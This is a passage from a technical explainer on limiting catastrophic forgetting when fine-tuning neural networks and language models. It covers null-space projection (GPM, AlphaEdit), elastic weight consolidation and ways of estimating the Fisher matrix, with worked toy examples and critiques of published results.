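| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 10 | 6.1 | 58.3% |
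| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 20 | 7.2 | 59.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 50 | 11.6 | 57.1% |

A larger free space caused more forgetting in both benchmarks but also let the network learn new tasks better. On CIFAR-100, the improved learning outweighed the forgetting up to a = 50. On the longer TinyImageNet sequence, it stopped doing so somewhere after a = 20. The best threshold therefore depends on how much the developer values the new task and cannot be determined from C alone.

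### How the free space fills up

A layer with n inputs has n independent input directions, and GPM reserves some of them for each retained task. Saha and colleagues list how many directions GPM added per task in one run on the shuffled digits. In the second layer, which had 100 inputs, GPM reserved 60 directions for the first task and 22, 11, 4, 2 and 1 for the next five. This used all 100 directions, so the layer could not change during the last four tasks. The first layer had 784 inputs, and GPM had reserved 543 directions after ten tasks, so that layer could still change.

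Similar tasks fill the space more slowly because they share directions. Twenty tasks from one collection of photographs used 76% of GPM's maximum memory, while five unrelated image datasets used 78%. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a network cannot learn anything new once the memory is full, and that a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of unrelated tasks this way.

For a language model, the retained set is usually one broad sample rather than a sequence of tasks, so its inputs can occupy much of the layer's input space from the start.

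### AlphaEdit

Fact-editing methods calculate the weight update ΔW directly instead of using gradient descent. They treat the second matrix in a transformer's feed-forward block as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the layer's input when the model processes, for example, a phrase about where the latest Olympic Games took place, and the value is the output from which later layers produce the city. To change the fact, a method first finds a value that makes the model give the new answer, then calculates a ΔW so that the updated matrix maps the old key to the new value.

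Let the columns of K₁ be the keys to edit and those of V₁ their new values, so that R = V₁ − WK₁ is the required change in output. Let K₀ hold the retained keys and K_p the keys of earlier edits. MEMIT, an established editor, penalises changes to the outputs for K₀ and K_p. Its solution is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(K_pK_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, drop the penalty on K₀ and require the update to have the form ΔP, where P is the projector from the algorithm above. They choose Δ to minimise

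‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖².

The first term asks for the new values, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects earlier edits. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix.

With a single key k, a required change r and no earlier edits, the formula implies that the update changes the output for k by r·s/(1 + s), where s is the squared length of Pk, the part of the key in the free space. In the three-input example, only the direction with eigenvalue 0.0001 is free. If the key has a component of 3 along it, s is 9 and the edit achieves 90% of the required change. If the component is 0.1, the edit achieves about 1%. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) also describes edits losing strength when their keys overlap heavily with the protected directions. This is a particular problem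 for facts, because the key for a new fact is likely to resemble the keys for old ones.

Without the second term, the edit could succeed fully, but only with a large weight change. If the edit's input has a component of 0.1 in the free direction, changing the output by 1 takes a weight change of length 10. This is how changes as large as the one in the example can arise.

The two formulas also differ in how they treat directions with intermediate eigenvalues. MEMIT's K₀K₀ᵀ term penalises updates along a direction more heavily the larger its eigenvalue. AlphaEdit either blocks updates along a direction or allows them. Fang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01 in their experiments, so directions with eigenvalues of 0.0001 and 0.009 are treated the same. Liu and colleagues measured the resulting damage over 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B. The change in the layer's outputs for retained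 keys kept growing under AlphaEdit, and was often larger than under MEMIT, which isn't designed to preserve those outputs exactly. Their fix restores the penalty on K₀ within the allowed directions, so that the update is weighted towards those with the smallest eigenvalues.

The right cut-off also depends on the scale of the inputs. Doubling every input quadruples every eigenvalue, so a cut-off that suits one model may be too strict or too loose for another. When Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tuned AlphaEdit for three models in *Moir*, they searched cut-offs from 0.0005 to 0.02.

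### The retained inputs decide what is protected

Kwon and colleagues describe MEMIT and AlphaEdit as input-side projections, meaning that the retained data influence an edit only through the matrix C. They prove that also protecting the outputs that matter most to later layers would not change the edit if it must reach its target exactly. Suppose an edit is penalized by the mean squared change along each output direction, weighted by that direction's importance. The condition ΔWK₁ = R fixes the required change along each output direction separately, so the problem splits into one problem per direction. The importance only multiplies each direction's penalty by a constant, which does not change the edit that minimizes it.

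The result does not extend to ordinary fine-tuning, where the new loss does not specify a layer's outputs. Training can then change some outputs rather than others, and information about their importance can help select which ones.

The capabilities these editors preserve, however, depend on the text used to compute C. This is usually 100,000 Wikipedia articles, which contain little mathematics or code. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits with this sample, Qwen3-8B scored 10.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, but retained its general knowledge. When Kwon and colleagues instead computed C from text generated by Qwen3-8B, the model scored 79.9%. They started each text from one random token because the model otherwise mostly produced chatbot openings such as "Certainly!".

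In the three-input example, a direction that encyclopedia text hardly uses would have an eigenvalue near zero, so the editor would allow weight changes along it. If a mathematics problem's input has a component of 2 along that direction, a weight change of length 10 along it moves the layer's output for that problem by 20. Adding more Wikipedia text would not prevent this, because the eigenvalue would stay just as small.

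A further experiment supports this explanation for mathematics but not for code. Kwon and colleagues made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2, a model with public training data, using MEMIT with three versions of C:

| Source of C | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| The usual Wikipedia sample | 35.2% | 14.0% |
| A different Wikipedia sample | 37.8% | 23.2% |
| The model's own pre-training mixture | 48.5% | 23.8% |

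Most of the improvement in mathematics came from the broader data, but nearly all of the improvement in coding came from replacing one Wikipedia sample with another. The broader mixture added only one more solved coding problem out of 164. Kwon and colleagues also leave open whether the edited models' reasoning broke down or only the format of their answers, and their scoring of GSM8K was strict about format.

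A developer who knows which abilities matter can sample inputs for them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Search and Recommendation in LLMs via Gradient Multi-Subspace Tuning*, use general-domain text to protect a language model's broad knowledge while training it for search and recommendation. *Fora* (2026) computes a separate C for each capability to be kept, using unlabelled examples of it. It contrasts this with protecting the leading singular directions of the weight matrix, as Chavan and colleagues did in the experiment with Adam. The weights are large along those directions, but the capability may be active along others.

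## Penalising changes with a diagonal Fisher matrix

Null-space projection needs a cut-off between the directions training may use and those it may not. A quadratic penalty needs no cut-off because it can penalise changes more heavily in directions that matter more. The best-known penalty of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They compare it to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with a stiffer spring for weights that matter more to the old task. Like OGD, EWC relies on the new task having a solution close to the old one.

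### From Bayes' rule to a spring on each weight

The strength of the penalty on each weight comes from probability theory. The output of a network with weights θ can define a probability p(y|x, θ) for each possible label y of an input x, and most losses are then −log p for the correct label. Cross-entropy has this form. The squared loss ½(output − target)² also has it, up to a constant, if the label is the output plus Gaussian noise of variance one. Bayesian statistics also assigns a probability distribution to the weights, called the prior before the data are observed and the posterior afterwards.

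Let D_old and D_new be the two datasets, and let L_new be the new loss summed over examples. If the datasets are independent once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

−log p(θ | D_old, D_new) = L_new(θ) − log p(θ | D_old) + constant.

The posterior after the old task becomes the prior for the new one. This step is exact, and minimising the right-hand side would give the same weights as training on both datasets at once. But the old posterior is intractable for a neural network, so EWC approximates it.

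The Laplace approximation applies the earlier Taylor expansion to −log p(θ | D_old), again assuming that θ₀ is a local minimum and that fine-tuning stays close to it. This leaves ½ΔᵀHΔ plus a constant, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on θ₀. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, notes that the approximation becomes exact with infinite data, under some regularity conditions. With finite data, it tends to make the posterior too narrow, which overstates how tightly the old task constrains the weights.

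The next step replaces the Hessian H with the Fisher matrix F. For a retained input x, draw a label from the model's own predictions, take the gradient of log p(y|x, θ) at θ₀, and multiply every pair of its entries to form a matrix. F is the average of these matrices over inputs and labels. To see how it relates to the Hessian, differentiate the loss on one example twice:

−∇² log p = (∇ log p)(∇ log p)ᵀ − (∇²p)/p.

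Averaging over labels drawn from the model's predictions turns the last term into the sum of ∇²p over all labels. That sum is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1, so the term is zero and only F is left.

But the real labels did not come from the model's predictions, so replacing H with N·F, where N is the number of old examples, assumes that the model predicts the old labels almost perfectly. This replacement also ignores the curvature of the original prior. Huszár's version keeps that curvature. If the prior corresponds to ordinary weight decay, it adds the same constant to every weight's penalty coefficient.

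Computing the Fisher matrix F requires only first derivatives, and F never has negative curvature. The Hessian can have negative curvature away from a minimum, and a penalty that used it would then reward moving the parameters away from θ₀. Computing F with the labels in the data gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which can vanish when the model fits those labels well.

Finally, EWC drops the off-diagonal entries of F, which assumes that the damage from changing one weight does not depend on changes to the others. Each weight keeps a single importance value Fᵢ, the average squared derivative of log p with respect to that weight. An adjustable λ takes the place of N, and training minimises

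L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)².

### The penalty as a distance between predictions

Two of these assumptions look weak for a language model, because its training seldom ends at a minimum and it predicts the next token far from perfectly. A second derivation requires neither assumption.

It starts from the KL divergence between the old model's predictions and the new model's, averaged over the retained inputs:

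KL = average of [log p(y|x, θ₀) − log p(y|x, θ)], with y drawn from the old model.

As Shi and colleagues showed, the divergence and its slope are both zero at θ₀, so only the second-order term is left. The Hessian in that term is the average of −∇² log p over labels that the model itself predicts, and the identity above shows that this is exactly F. For small changes, then,

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

The argument doesn't require θ₀ to be a good model, because the divergence compares the fine-tuned model with the old one, not with the correct answers. A half-trained network also has a Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive its predictions are to small changes in its weights.

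In the Bayesian interpretation, the penalty substitutes for the old loss, whereas in the KL interpretation it preserves the old model's behaviour, including its mistakes. It therefore penalises correcting an old answer as much as spoiling one, which suits a developer who wants the rest of the model's behaviour left alone. The approximation still requires small parameter changes, and EWC still ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix.

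Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, gives a third reading, which ties EWC to gradient projection. Suppose that the loss on each old example should stay the same. To first order, the change in the loss on example k is gₖᵀΔ, where gₖ is its gradient. Squaring these changes and adding them up gives

Δᵀ(g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + …)Δ,

and the matrix in the middle is the empirical Fisher, up to scale. Projection would force every gₖᵀΔ to zero, whereas the penalty charges for its square. Wiest points out that the penalty also inherits the weakness of loss gradients. Examples that the model fits well have small gradients and hardly count, although later training can still make the model forget them.

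### The cost of the full matrix

The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill 98 million terabytes at two bytes each. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing half of it would be enough, but that would still take 49 million terabytes. The diagonal takes 14 gigabytes, and the penalty also needs a copy of θ₀, which takes another 14. Neither grows with the number of retained examples, unlike OGD's store of gradients. Kirkpatrick and colleagues state that EWC's run time is linear in both the number of weights and the number of examples.

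We can use the full matrix without writing it out by storing the gradients that make it up. *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (Heckel, 2021) considers models that are linear in their weights and use the squared loss. It shows that a penalty built from the output gradients of all the old examples, with λ = 1, gives exactly the same weights as training on all the data together. For large networks, however, the gradients would take up more memory than the old training data. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) uses K-FAC, a compromise that keeps some of the interactions within each layer.

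### What the diagonal loses

The two-weight model shows the effect of dropping the interactions between weights. Its old input is (1, 1). If we read the squared loss as Gaussian, the gradient of log p is (y − output)·(1, 1). When y is drawn from the model's own predictions, (y − output)² averages to the noise variance, which is 1. The Fisher matrix is therefore the all-ones matrix, the same as the Hessian of the old loss.

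With the full matrix, the penalty is (λ/2)(Δ₁ + Δ₂)². At (3, −1), Δ = (2, −2), so the penalty and the new loss are both zero, and training ends there for any positive λ. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first three steps take the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 1), (2, 0.5) and (2.25, 0.25). The penalty's gradient is λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂)·(1, 1). This is zero at θ₀, so the first step does the same damage as plain training. After that, the penalty pushes θ₂ down whenever θ₂ has not fully offset the rise in θ₁.

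That push on θ₂ comes from the off-diagonal entries. Keeping only the diagonal, (1, 1), gives the penalty (λ/2)(Δ₁² + Δ₂²). Training then leaves θ₂ unchanged, because the new loss does not depend on it and the penalty's gradient with respect to θ₂ is zero at Δ₂ = 0. With λ = 1, training goes from (1, 1) to (2, 1) in one step and stops. The new task's output is 2 but its target is 3, and the old task's output is 3 but its target is 2. Each error is half what it would be if training ignored the corresponding task, even though some parameter values solve both tasks perfectly.

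The diagonal misprices the two directions in opposite ways:

| Change Δ | Rise in the old loss, ½ΔᵀFΔ | Charge with the diagonal (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The diagonal penalty is the same for both changes, although the first is harmless and the second does twice as much damage as the penalty estimates. The underestimate grows as more weights act together. If 1,000 weights all multiplied the same input value, raising them all by the same amount would do a million times as much damage as raising one of them by that amount, but the diagonal penalty would be only a thousand times as large.

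Penalising harmless directions may be just as common. Heckel gives the example of a network with 397,510 weights trained on 60,000 images of digits. With one output gradient per image, the full matrix penalises changes in at most 60,000 independent directions and leaves at least 337,510 free. The diagonal matrix penalises changes to every weight whose entry is not zero.

This problem does not arise if different tasks depend on different weights. If the old input had been (0, 1), the full Fisher matrix would have had a single nonzero entry, on the diagonal, and EWC would have held θ₂ in place while θ₁ moved freely to 3. Heckel proves that EWC can fail to prevent catastrophic forgetting when the diagonal is a poor approximation of the Hessian, even if everything else is ideal. But he also proves that EWC can work optimally despite a poor approximation, on a simplified version of the benchmark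 that shuffles the pixels of digits.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their importance values by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout. The network tolerated more noise when they put most of it on the weights with low Fisher values than when they spread it evenly, so the diagonal does carry information about importance. They then confined the noise to the null space of the Fisher matrix, where it should have had no effect, but it did as much harm as the noise that merely favoured weights with low Fisher values. They concluded that EWC is overconfident that some weights are unimportant.

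The missing off-diagonal entries are unlikely to be the cause. If a weight's diagonal entry is exactly zero, its gradient was zero for every example and label in the average, so its off-diagonal entries are all zero too. More likely, the noise moved the weights outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds, or the sample of game states left out some situations in which those weights matter.

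### What λ trades

In the two-weight model, EWC stops at θ₁ = 1 + 2/(1 + λ) and leaves θ₂ at 1. Changing λ moves the end point along a line between the old solution and the one that plain training finds:

| λ | Final weights | Error on the new task | Error on the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | (2.82, 1) | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | (1.18, 1) | 1.82 | 0.18 |

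The two errors always add up to 2, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. No value of λ gives (3, −1). Tuning λ can find the best compromise the diagonal allows, but it can't make up for the interactions the diagonal leaves out.

Suppose the new loss has curvature h along weight i and does not couple it to the other weights. EWC then moves that weight a fraction h/(h + λFᵢ) of the way to its new optimum. Weights with a small Fᵢ go nearly all the way and weights with a large Fᵢ hardly move, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues intended. With an equal penalty on every weight, the fraction would not depend on Fᵢ. Because λ and Fᵢ appear only as a product, a hundredfold error in the scale of the Fisher values has the same effect as a hundredfold error in λ.

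A good λ in one study is therefore a poor guide to the best λ in another. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that the best value for the same network and tasks could differ by orders of magnitude depending on how the program computed the Fisher values. The best λ also varies with the kind of problem. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, searched for λ between 10 and 25 for handwritten characters and between 500 and 3,000 for Atari games.

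The Bayesian derivation suggests setting λ to N_old/N_new when L_new is an average over N_new examples instead of a sum. Dividing the whole objective by N_new turns the factor N in front of the Fisher matrix into this ratio. If each token counts as an example, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 10 million would get a λ of one million. This weighting is right for someone who considers every token equally informative, but developers usually want the new data to count for far more than its share, so they tune λ instead.

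A large λ can also make training unstable. Gradient descent on a quadratic diverges when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, and the penalty adds λFᵢ to the curvature along each weight. When λ is large, the most important weight therefore limits the learning rate for all the others. In the two-weight model, the curvature along θ₁ is 1 + λ, so with a learning rate of 0.5, any λ above 3 makes the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step.

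### Several tasks in a row

A language model often goes through several rounds of fine-tuning, and each round should preserve what the model learned in earlier ones. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed two penalties, one for moving away from the weights reached after the first task and one for moving away from those reached after the second. Huszár showed that using both penalties counts the first task twice.

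Suppose a model with a single weight θ is trained in turn on three tasks with losses ½θ², ½(θ − 6)² and ½(θ − 6)², and that λ and every Fisher value equal 1. Training on all three together would give θ = 4, the mean of 0, 6 and 6. After the first task, the weight is at 0. On the second task, EWC adds a quadratic penalty centred at 0, so training ends at 3, halfway between 0 and 6. On the third task, EWC applies one penalty centred at 0 and another at 3, so training ends at the mean of 0, 3 and 6, which is 3.

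The value 3 was already a compromise with the first task, so adding a separate spring at 0 counts that task twice. The first task then gets half of the total influence, the second a sixth and the third a third. Applying the Laplace approximation recursively instead gives a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all the earlier tasks added together. In the example, this penalty is one spring at 3 with a stiffness of 2, and the weight settles at the correct value of 4.

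The single penalty also saves memory, since it needs only one set of weights and one running sum regardless of the number of tasks. Huszár offers a version with separate penalties for people who want to revisit old datasets. It corrects each centre for the influence of earlier tasks. For the second task in the example, the corrected centre is 6, the best value for that task alone. He adds that the bias could go unnoticed in experiments, because tuning λ separately for each task can offset it.

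In a published reply, the DeepMind team defended its original penalty as empirically valid. Schwarz and colleagues, who included three members of that team, then questioned how the correction would work in real networks. The single penalty has no term holding the weights near the solutions to older tasks. Its Fisher values also go out of date, because each describes the network's sensitivity at the weights it had when its task ended. Both objections concern nonlinear networks. The correction works perfectly in the one-weight example because the curvature there is the same everywhere.

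Schwarz and colleagues nevertheless adopted a single penalty, with one addition. Their method, online EWC, shrinks the accumulated Fisher values by a factor γ, slightly below 1, each time a task ends:

F*ₖ = γF*ₖ₋₁ + Fₖ.

When training on the next task, the penalty uses γF*ₖ and centres on the latest weights. Without γ, the penalty would grow stronger with every task until the network could no longer learn. With γ = 0.95 and tasks of equal importance, its total strength levels off at 19 times that of a single task. This deliberately allows the network to forget older tasks. By the fiftieth task, the first task's Fisher values count for only 8% as much as they did originally. Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's Fisher values to a common size, so that a task does not get more protection merely because its predictions are more sensitive to the weights.

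The results of their comparisons between the two versions depend on how long the network trains. When a small network trained for only 500 or 1,000 steps on each of five shuffled-pixel tasks, it remembered the early tasks better with the original penalties. At 10,000 steps per task, holding on to the early weights made the most recent tasks harder to retain. This fits Huszár's derivation, which assumes that training on each task has reached an optimum.

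On 50 handwritten alphabets, online EWC averaged 70.0% accuracy after one pass and the original EWC averaged 67.3%, a gap well within the variation between task orders. After five passes, online EWC averaged 79.2% and the original 76.0%. For a network with 217,000 weights, the original method stored 11.1 million numbers and online EWC stored 446,000. This saving in memory is reason enough to prefer a single penalty when there are many tasks, regardless of how the double counting affects accuracy.

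Both versions still learned new tasks poorly when those tasks differed a lot from the old ones. On Atari games, both reached only about half the score of a network trained on the new game alone, while plain fine-tuning roughly matched or beat that network. Schwarz and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the build-up of Fisher penalties, but their figures do not quite support that. The original EWC reached 55% of the single-game score after one earlier game and 54% after five. A single penalty was therefore enough to cause nearly all of the loss, which suggests that the cause is λ or the diagonal approximation.

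## Estimating the Fisher values, and when they vanish

EWC needs one importance value per weight, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe how they computed it. As van de Ven points out, other researchers used several different calculations, all called Fisher information, and rarely said which. Some of these produce values that shrink towards zero on the examples the model has learned best.

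### Four ways to compute the diagonal

The diagonal Fisher value for weight i is

Fᵢ = average over retained inputs x of Σ_y p(y|x, θ₀)·(∂ log p(y|x, θ₀)/∂θᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over every label y that the model could give. The exact estimator computes this sum as written, which takes one gradient per possible label for each input. That is affordable with two labels. A language model would need a gradient for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens at every position in the text.

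An estimator that needs less compute draws one label per input from the model's own predictions and squares the gradient for that label alone. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, meaning that it equals the exact value on average.

The empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the data, also requires one gradient per example, but adding more examples does not make it converge to the exact value.

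The fourth version is popular because of how PyTorch, a widely used programming library, handles gradients. PyTorch normally returns one combined gradient for a batch of examples, so squaring each example's gradient separately means processing the examples one at a time. Many EWC programs square the combined gradient instead, so gradients with opposite signs cancel before squaring. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3 for some weight, the average of their squares is 9 but the square of their average is 0. Van de Ven found this shortcut in two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, and thinks it is probably the most common version in published research.

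Squaring the summed gradient of a batch, instead of squaring each example's gradient separately, is harmful only with observed labels. When the labels are sampled from the model's predictions, each example's gradient averages to zero over the possible labels, so the products of different examples' gradients do too. The squared sum divided by the number of examples therefore still gives the right Fisher value on average.

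Van de Ven compared these estimators on two image benchmarks, handwritten digits (Split MNIST) and small photographs (Split CIFAR-10), each split into five tasks with two classes per task. Van de Ven trained a fully connected network on the digits and a small convolutional network on the photographs, with 2,000 steps per task. Each estimator was tested with a wide range of λ, and each setting was run 30 times. The table gives the average final accuracy at the best λ.

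| Estimator | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time on Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.1% | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.9% | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled label | 99.1% | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Observed label | 99.1% | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Observed labels, whole batch squared | 99.1% | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 85.4% | 69.5% | 627 s |

On the photographs, the exact Fisher beat the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points. Van de Ven calls such differences significant, but each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are independent. Using any of these penalties, rather than none, added about 14 points.

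Tuning λ can mask large differences in scale between Fisher estimators. On the digits, all the estimators did about equally well, but the whole-batch version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Random cancellation accounts for some of this difference, since averaging 128 unrelated gradients before squaring shrinks the result by a factor of about 128.

### The objection to the empirical Fisher

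Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, had already argued against using observed labels. Their subject was optimisation, where the Fisher matrix serves as a measure of curvature for choosing better training steps. For the squared loss, write f for the model's output and r for the residual, output minus target. The two matrices are then

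empirical Fisher = average of r²·∇f∇fᵀ,

model Fisher = average of ∇f∇fᵀ.

As the residuals shrink, the Hessian approaches the model Fisher while the empirical Fisher goes to zero. The empirical Fisher therefore measures curvature worst when the model fits the data well, which is when EWC normally computes it.

Kunstner and colleagues argue that observed labels are as good as sampled ones only if the model can reproduce the true label probabilities and has enough data relative to its capacity. The usual defence of observed labels, that a well-trained model's predictions match the data, depends on both conditions. Large networks often fail the second because they can fit their training labels almost perfectly. High accuracy does not guarantee the first. In the paper's logistic-regression examples, the empirical Fisher was accurate for a classifier that got 73% of cases right but could be badly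 wrong for classifiers that got at least 85% right, because only the 73% classifier satisfied the model's assumptions. Kunstner and colleagues also note that convenience does not justify using observed labels, since using one sampled label takes no more computation than using the observed one.

Their argument does not settle whether EWC should use the empirical Fisher, because a penalty can be useful without measuring curvature. Wiest's derivation, described in the previous section, obtains the empirical Fisher from the requirement that each old example's loss stay the same to first order. The more serious problem for EWC is which examples influence the penalty.

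### Why well-fitted examples fade

The two-weight model fits its old task exactly, so the gradient for the observed label is zero, which makes both empirical importance values zero. The penalty is then zero for every λ, and training ends at (3, 1), as it does without a penalty. The diagonal of the model Fisher is still (1, 1).

In classification the fading is gradual. Take a classifier with two labels and a single logit z, and let p be the probability it gives to the correct label. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)∇z for the correct label, up to sign, and p∇z for the wrong one. The empirical Fisher therefore weights the example's squared sensitivity, (∇z)², by (1 − p)². The model Fisher weights it by

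p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

As confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the empirical weight falls from 0.16 to 0.0001, a factor of 1,600. The model weight falls from 0.24 to 0.0099, a factor of about 24.

The model Fisher gives confident examples less weight because a small change in the logit hardly alters a prediction of 99%. But fine-tuning can make large changes. If it lowers that prediction to 50%, a change of 4.6 in the logit, the KL divergence from the old prediction is 0.64. Even with the model Fisher, which is the correct one, the quadratic approximation gives only ½ · 0.0099 · 4.6² ≈ 0.10, too low by a factor of six. With the empirical Fisher it gives 0.001.

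If every example's contribution to the empirical Fisher shrank by the same factor, a larger λ would fix the problem. But when the contributions shrink unevenly, the examples the model fits worst determine which weights the penalty protects, and a larger λ cannot correct this. Wiest showed this effect by training a network on a small two-class problem with 5% of the labels flipped. The mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance in the empirical Fisher matrix. A language model is unsure of many tokens in ordinary text, so its empirical Fisher is unlikely to vanish, but the tokens it predicts confidently will contribute little to it.

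Lim and See (2026), in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, encountered this problem when they trained a network to forecast how lithium-ion cells lose capacity. They trained it on three manufacturing batches in turn, with EWC between them. When they computed the Fisher values after training had converged, the penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. They squared mini-batch gradients, so cancellation between examples may also have contributed.

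To keep the Fisher values from vanishing, Lim and See computed them at the tenth pass through each batch's data, while the gradients were still sizeable. The penalty then has an effect, but it is centred on the final weights, while the values describe the network partway through training. Average error on test cells from the first batch still rose from 0.004 to 0.013 by the end, and the overall error was 3.3 times that of a network trained on all the batches together. Lim and See report no sequential run without the penalty, so it is hard to say how much the change helped. The model Fisher would have been a more natural choice, because for the squared loss it is the average squared gradient of the output, which needs no labels and does not shrink as the fit improves.

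### Reversing the logits

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) attributes EWC's poor results to vanishing importance values. Its method, EWC-DR, multiplies every logit by −1 while computing the importance values and leaves the rest of EWC unchanged. A network that was 99% sure of the correct label is then treated as giving it a probability near zero, so the loss gradient is large. For the single-logit classifier, well-fitted examples now count the most, because the weight on each example becomes p², which is 0.36 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.98 at 0.99.

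The reversal is a heuristic that Liu and Chang do not derive from a quantity that training should preserve, and it can protect the wrong weights. They argue that the correct class dominates because the reversed probabilities of the other classes stay small, but those probabilities must add up to nearly 1. With logits of 5 for the correct class and 0 and −5 for the others, almost all of the reversed probability goes to the class at −5, so its final-layer weights get nearly as much importance as those for the correct class. Liu and Chang criticise an earlier method, memory aware synapses (MAS), for the same problem of protecting the weights behind strongly negative logits. Their measurements suggest that the effect is milder in practice. For images of one class, the final-layer importance values added up to 41.4 for the correct class and 11.1 for the next highest, compared with 0.22 for the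 correct class under ordinary EWC.

EWC-DR did much better than EWC on image classification without stored examples, where the network must choose among all the classes it has seen so far. On 100 classes of small photographs split into ten equal tasks, final accuracy was 10.6% with EWC, 23.4% with MAS and 29.4% with EWC-DR. The largest gain over EWC was on a different set of photographs, where accuracy rose from 5.8% to 58.9%.

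These baselines are suspiciously weak. With ten classes per task, a network that remembered only the latest task perfectly would score 10%, so EWC was preserving almost nothing. Liu and Chang used PyCIL, one of the libraries that square whole-batch gradients, and their pseudocode does the same. They did not test the exact or sampled Fisher. Reversal also made the correct class's importance values about 190 times larger, but they show how accuracy varies with λ only for EWC-DR, not for EWC. Some of the gain could therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better choice of weights.

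The same doubt applies to their test on a vision-language model, which learned four tasks in turn with hyperparameters from an existing benchmark. The second task was to judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. After the last task, accuracy on the second had fallen from 73% to 52% with EWC and to 67% with EWC-DR. Accuracy on the last task was 59% with both methods. The EWC penalty evidently did not hold back new learning, so it may have been possible to raise λ without harming it.

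Other studies do not consistently favour the reversal. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) screened EWC and EWC-DR on a language model with one billion parameters, and EWC performed better. Wiest's comparisons are mixed.

### Normalising each example's gradient

Wiest's method, Improved EWC (IEWC), removes the effect of fit by changing what the penalty preserves. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of an example's outputs with respect to the weights, and let r now be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to those outputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is g = Jᵀr, which is small for a well-fitted example even if the outputs are very sensitive to the weights.

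A weight change Δ moves the outputs by about JΔ and changes the loss by about rᵀJΔ = gᵀΔ. EWC with the empirical Fisher penalises the square of that change in loss. IEWC instead penalises how far the outputs move from the surface on which the loss keeps its old value. Close to the old outputs, this surface is nearly a flat plane at right angles to r. The distance from the plane is the component of JΔ along r, which is |gᵀΔ|/‖r‖. Squaring this and averaging over the old examples gives ΔᵀMΔ, where

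M = average of ggᵀ/‖r‖².

EWC penalizes a parameter change according to its estimated effect on the old task's loss, not just how far the parameter moves. A parameter with a small Fisher value can therefore move far with little penalty.

In the two-weight model, g is r·(1, 1), so dividing its squared entries by r² gives a diagonal of (1, 1) for any nonzero residual, the same as the model Fisher. When the residual is zero, the formula becomes 0/0. Wiest's program then sets the importance to zero, so IEWC would fail on the running example, where the residual is zero.

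To keep the division stable, the program adds a small constant τ to ‖r‖², usually 1% of the median value across examples. Without it, the four methods weight the single-logit classifier's examples as follows:

| Method | Weight at confidence 0.6 | Weight at confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Model Fisher | 0.24 | 0.0099 |
| EWC-DR | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| IEWC | 1 | 1 |

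The constant τ can restore some of the fading. If the median example has a confidence of 0.6, then τ is 0.0016 and the weight at a confidence of 0.99 drops to 0.06, about 17 times smaller than the weight at 0.6. This is not far from the model Fisher's factor of 24.

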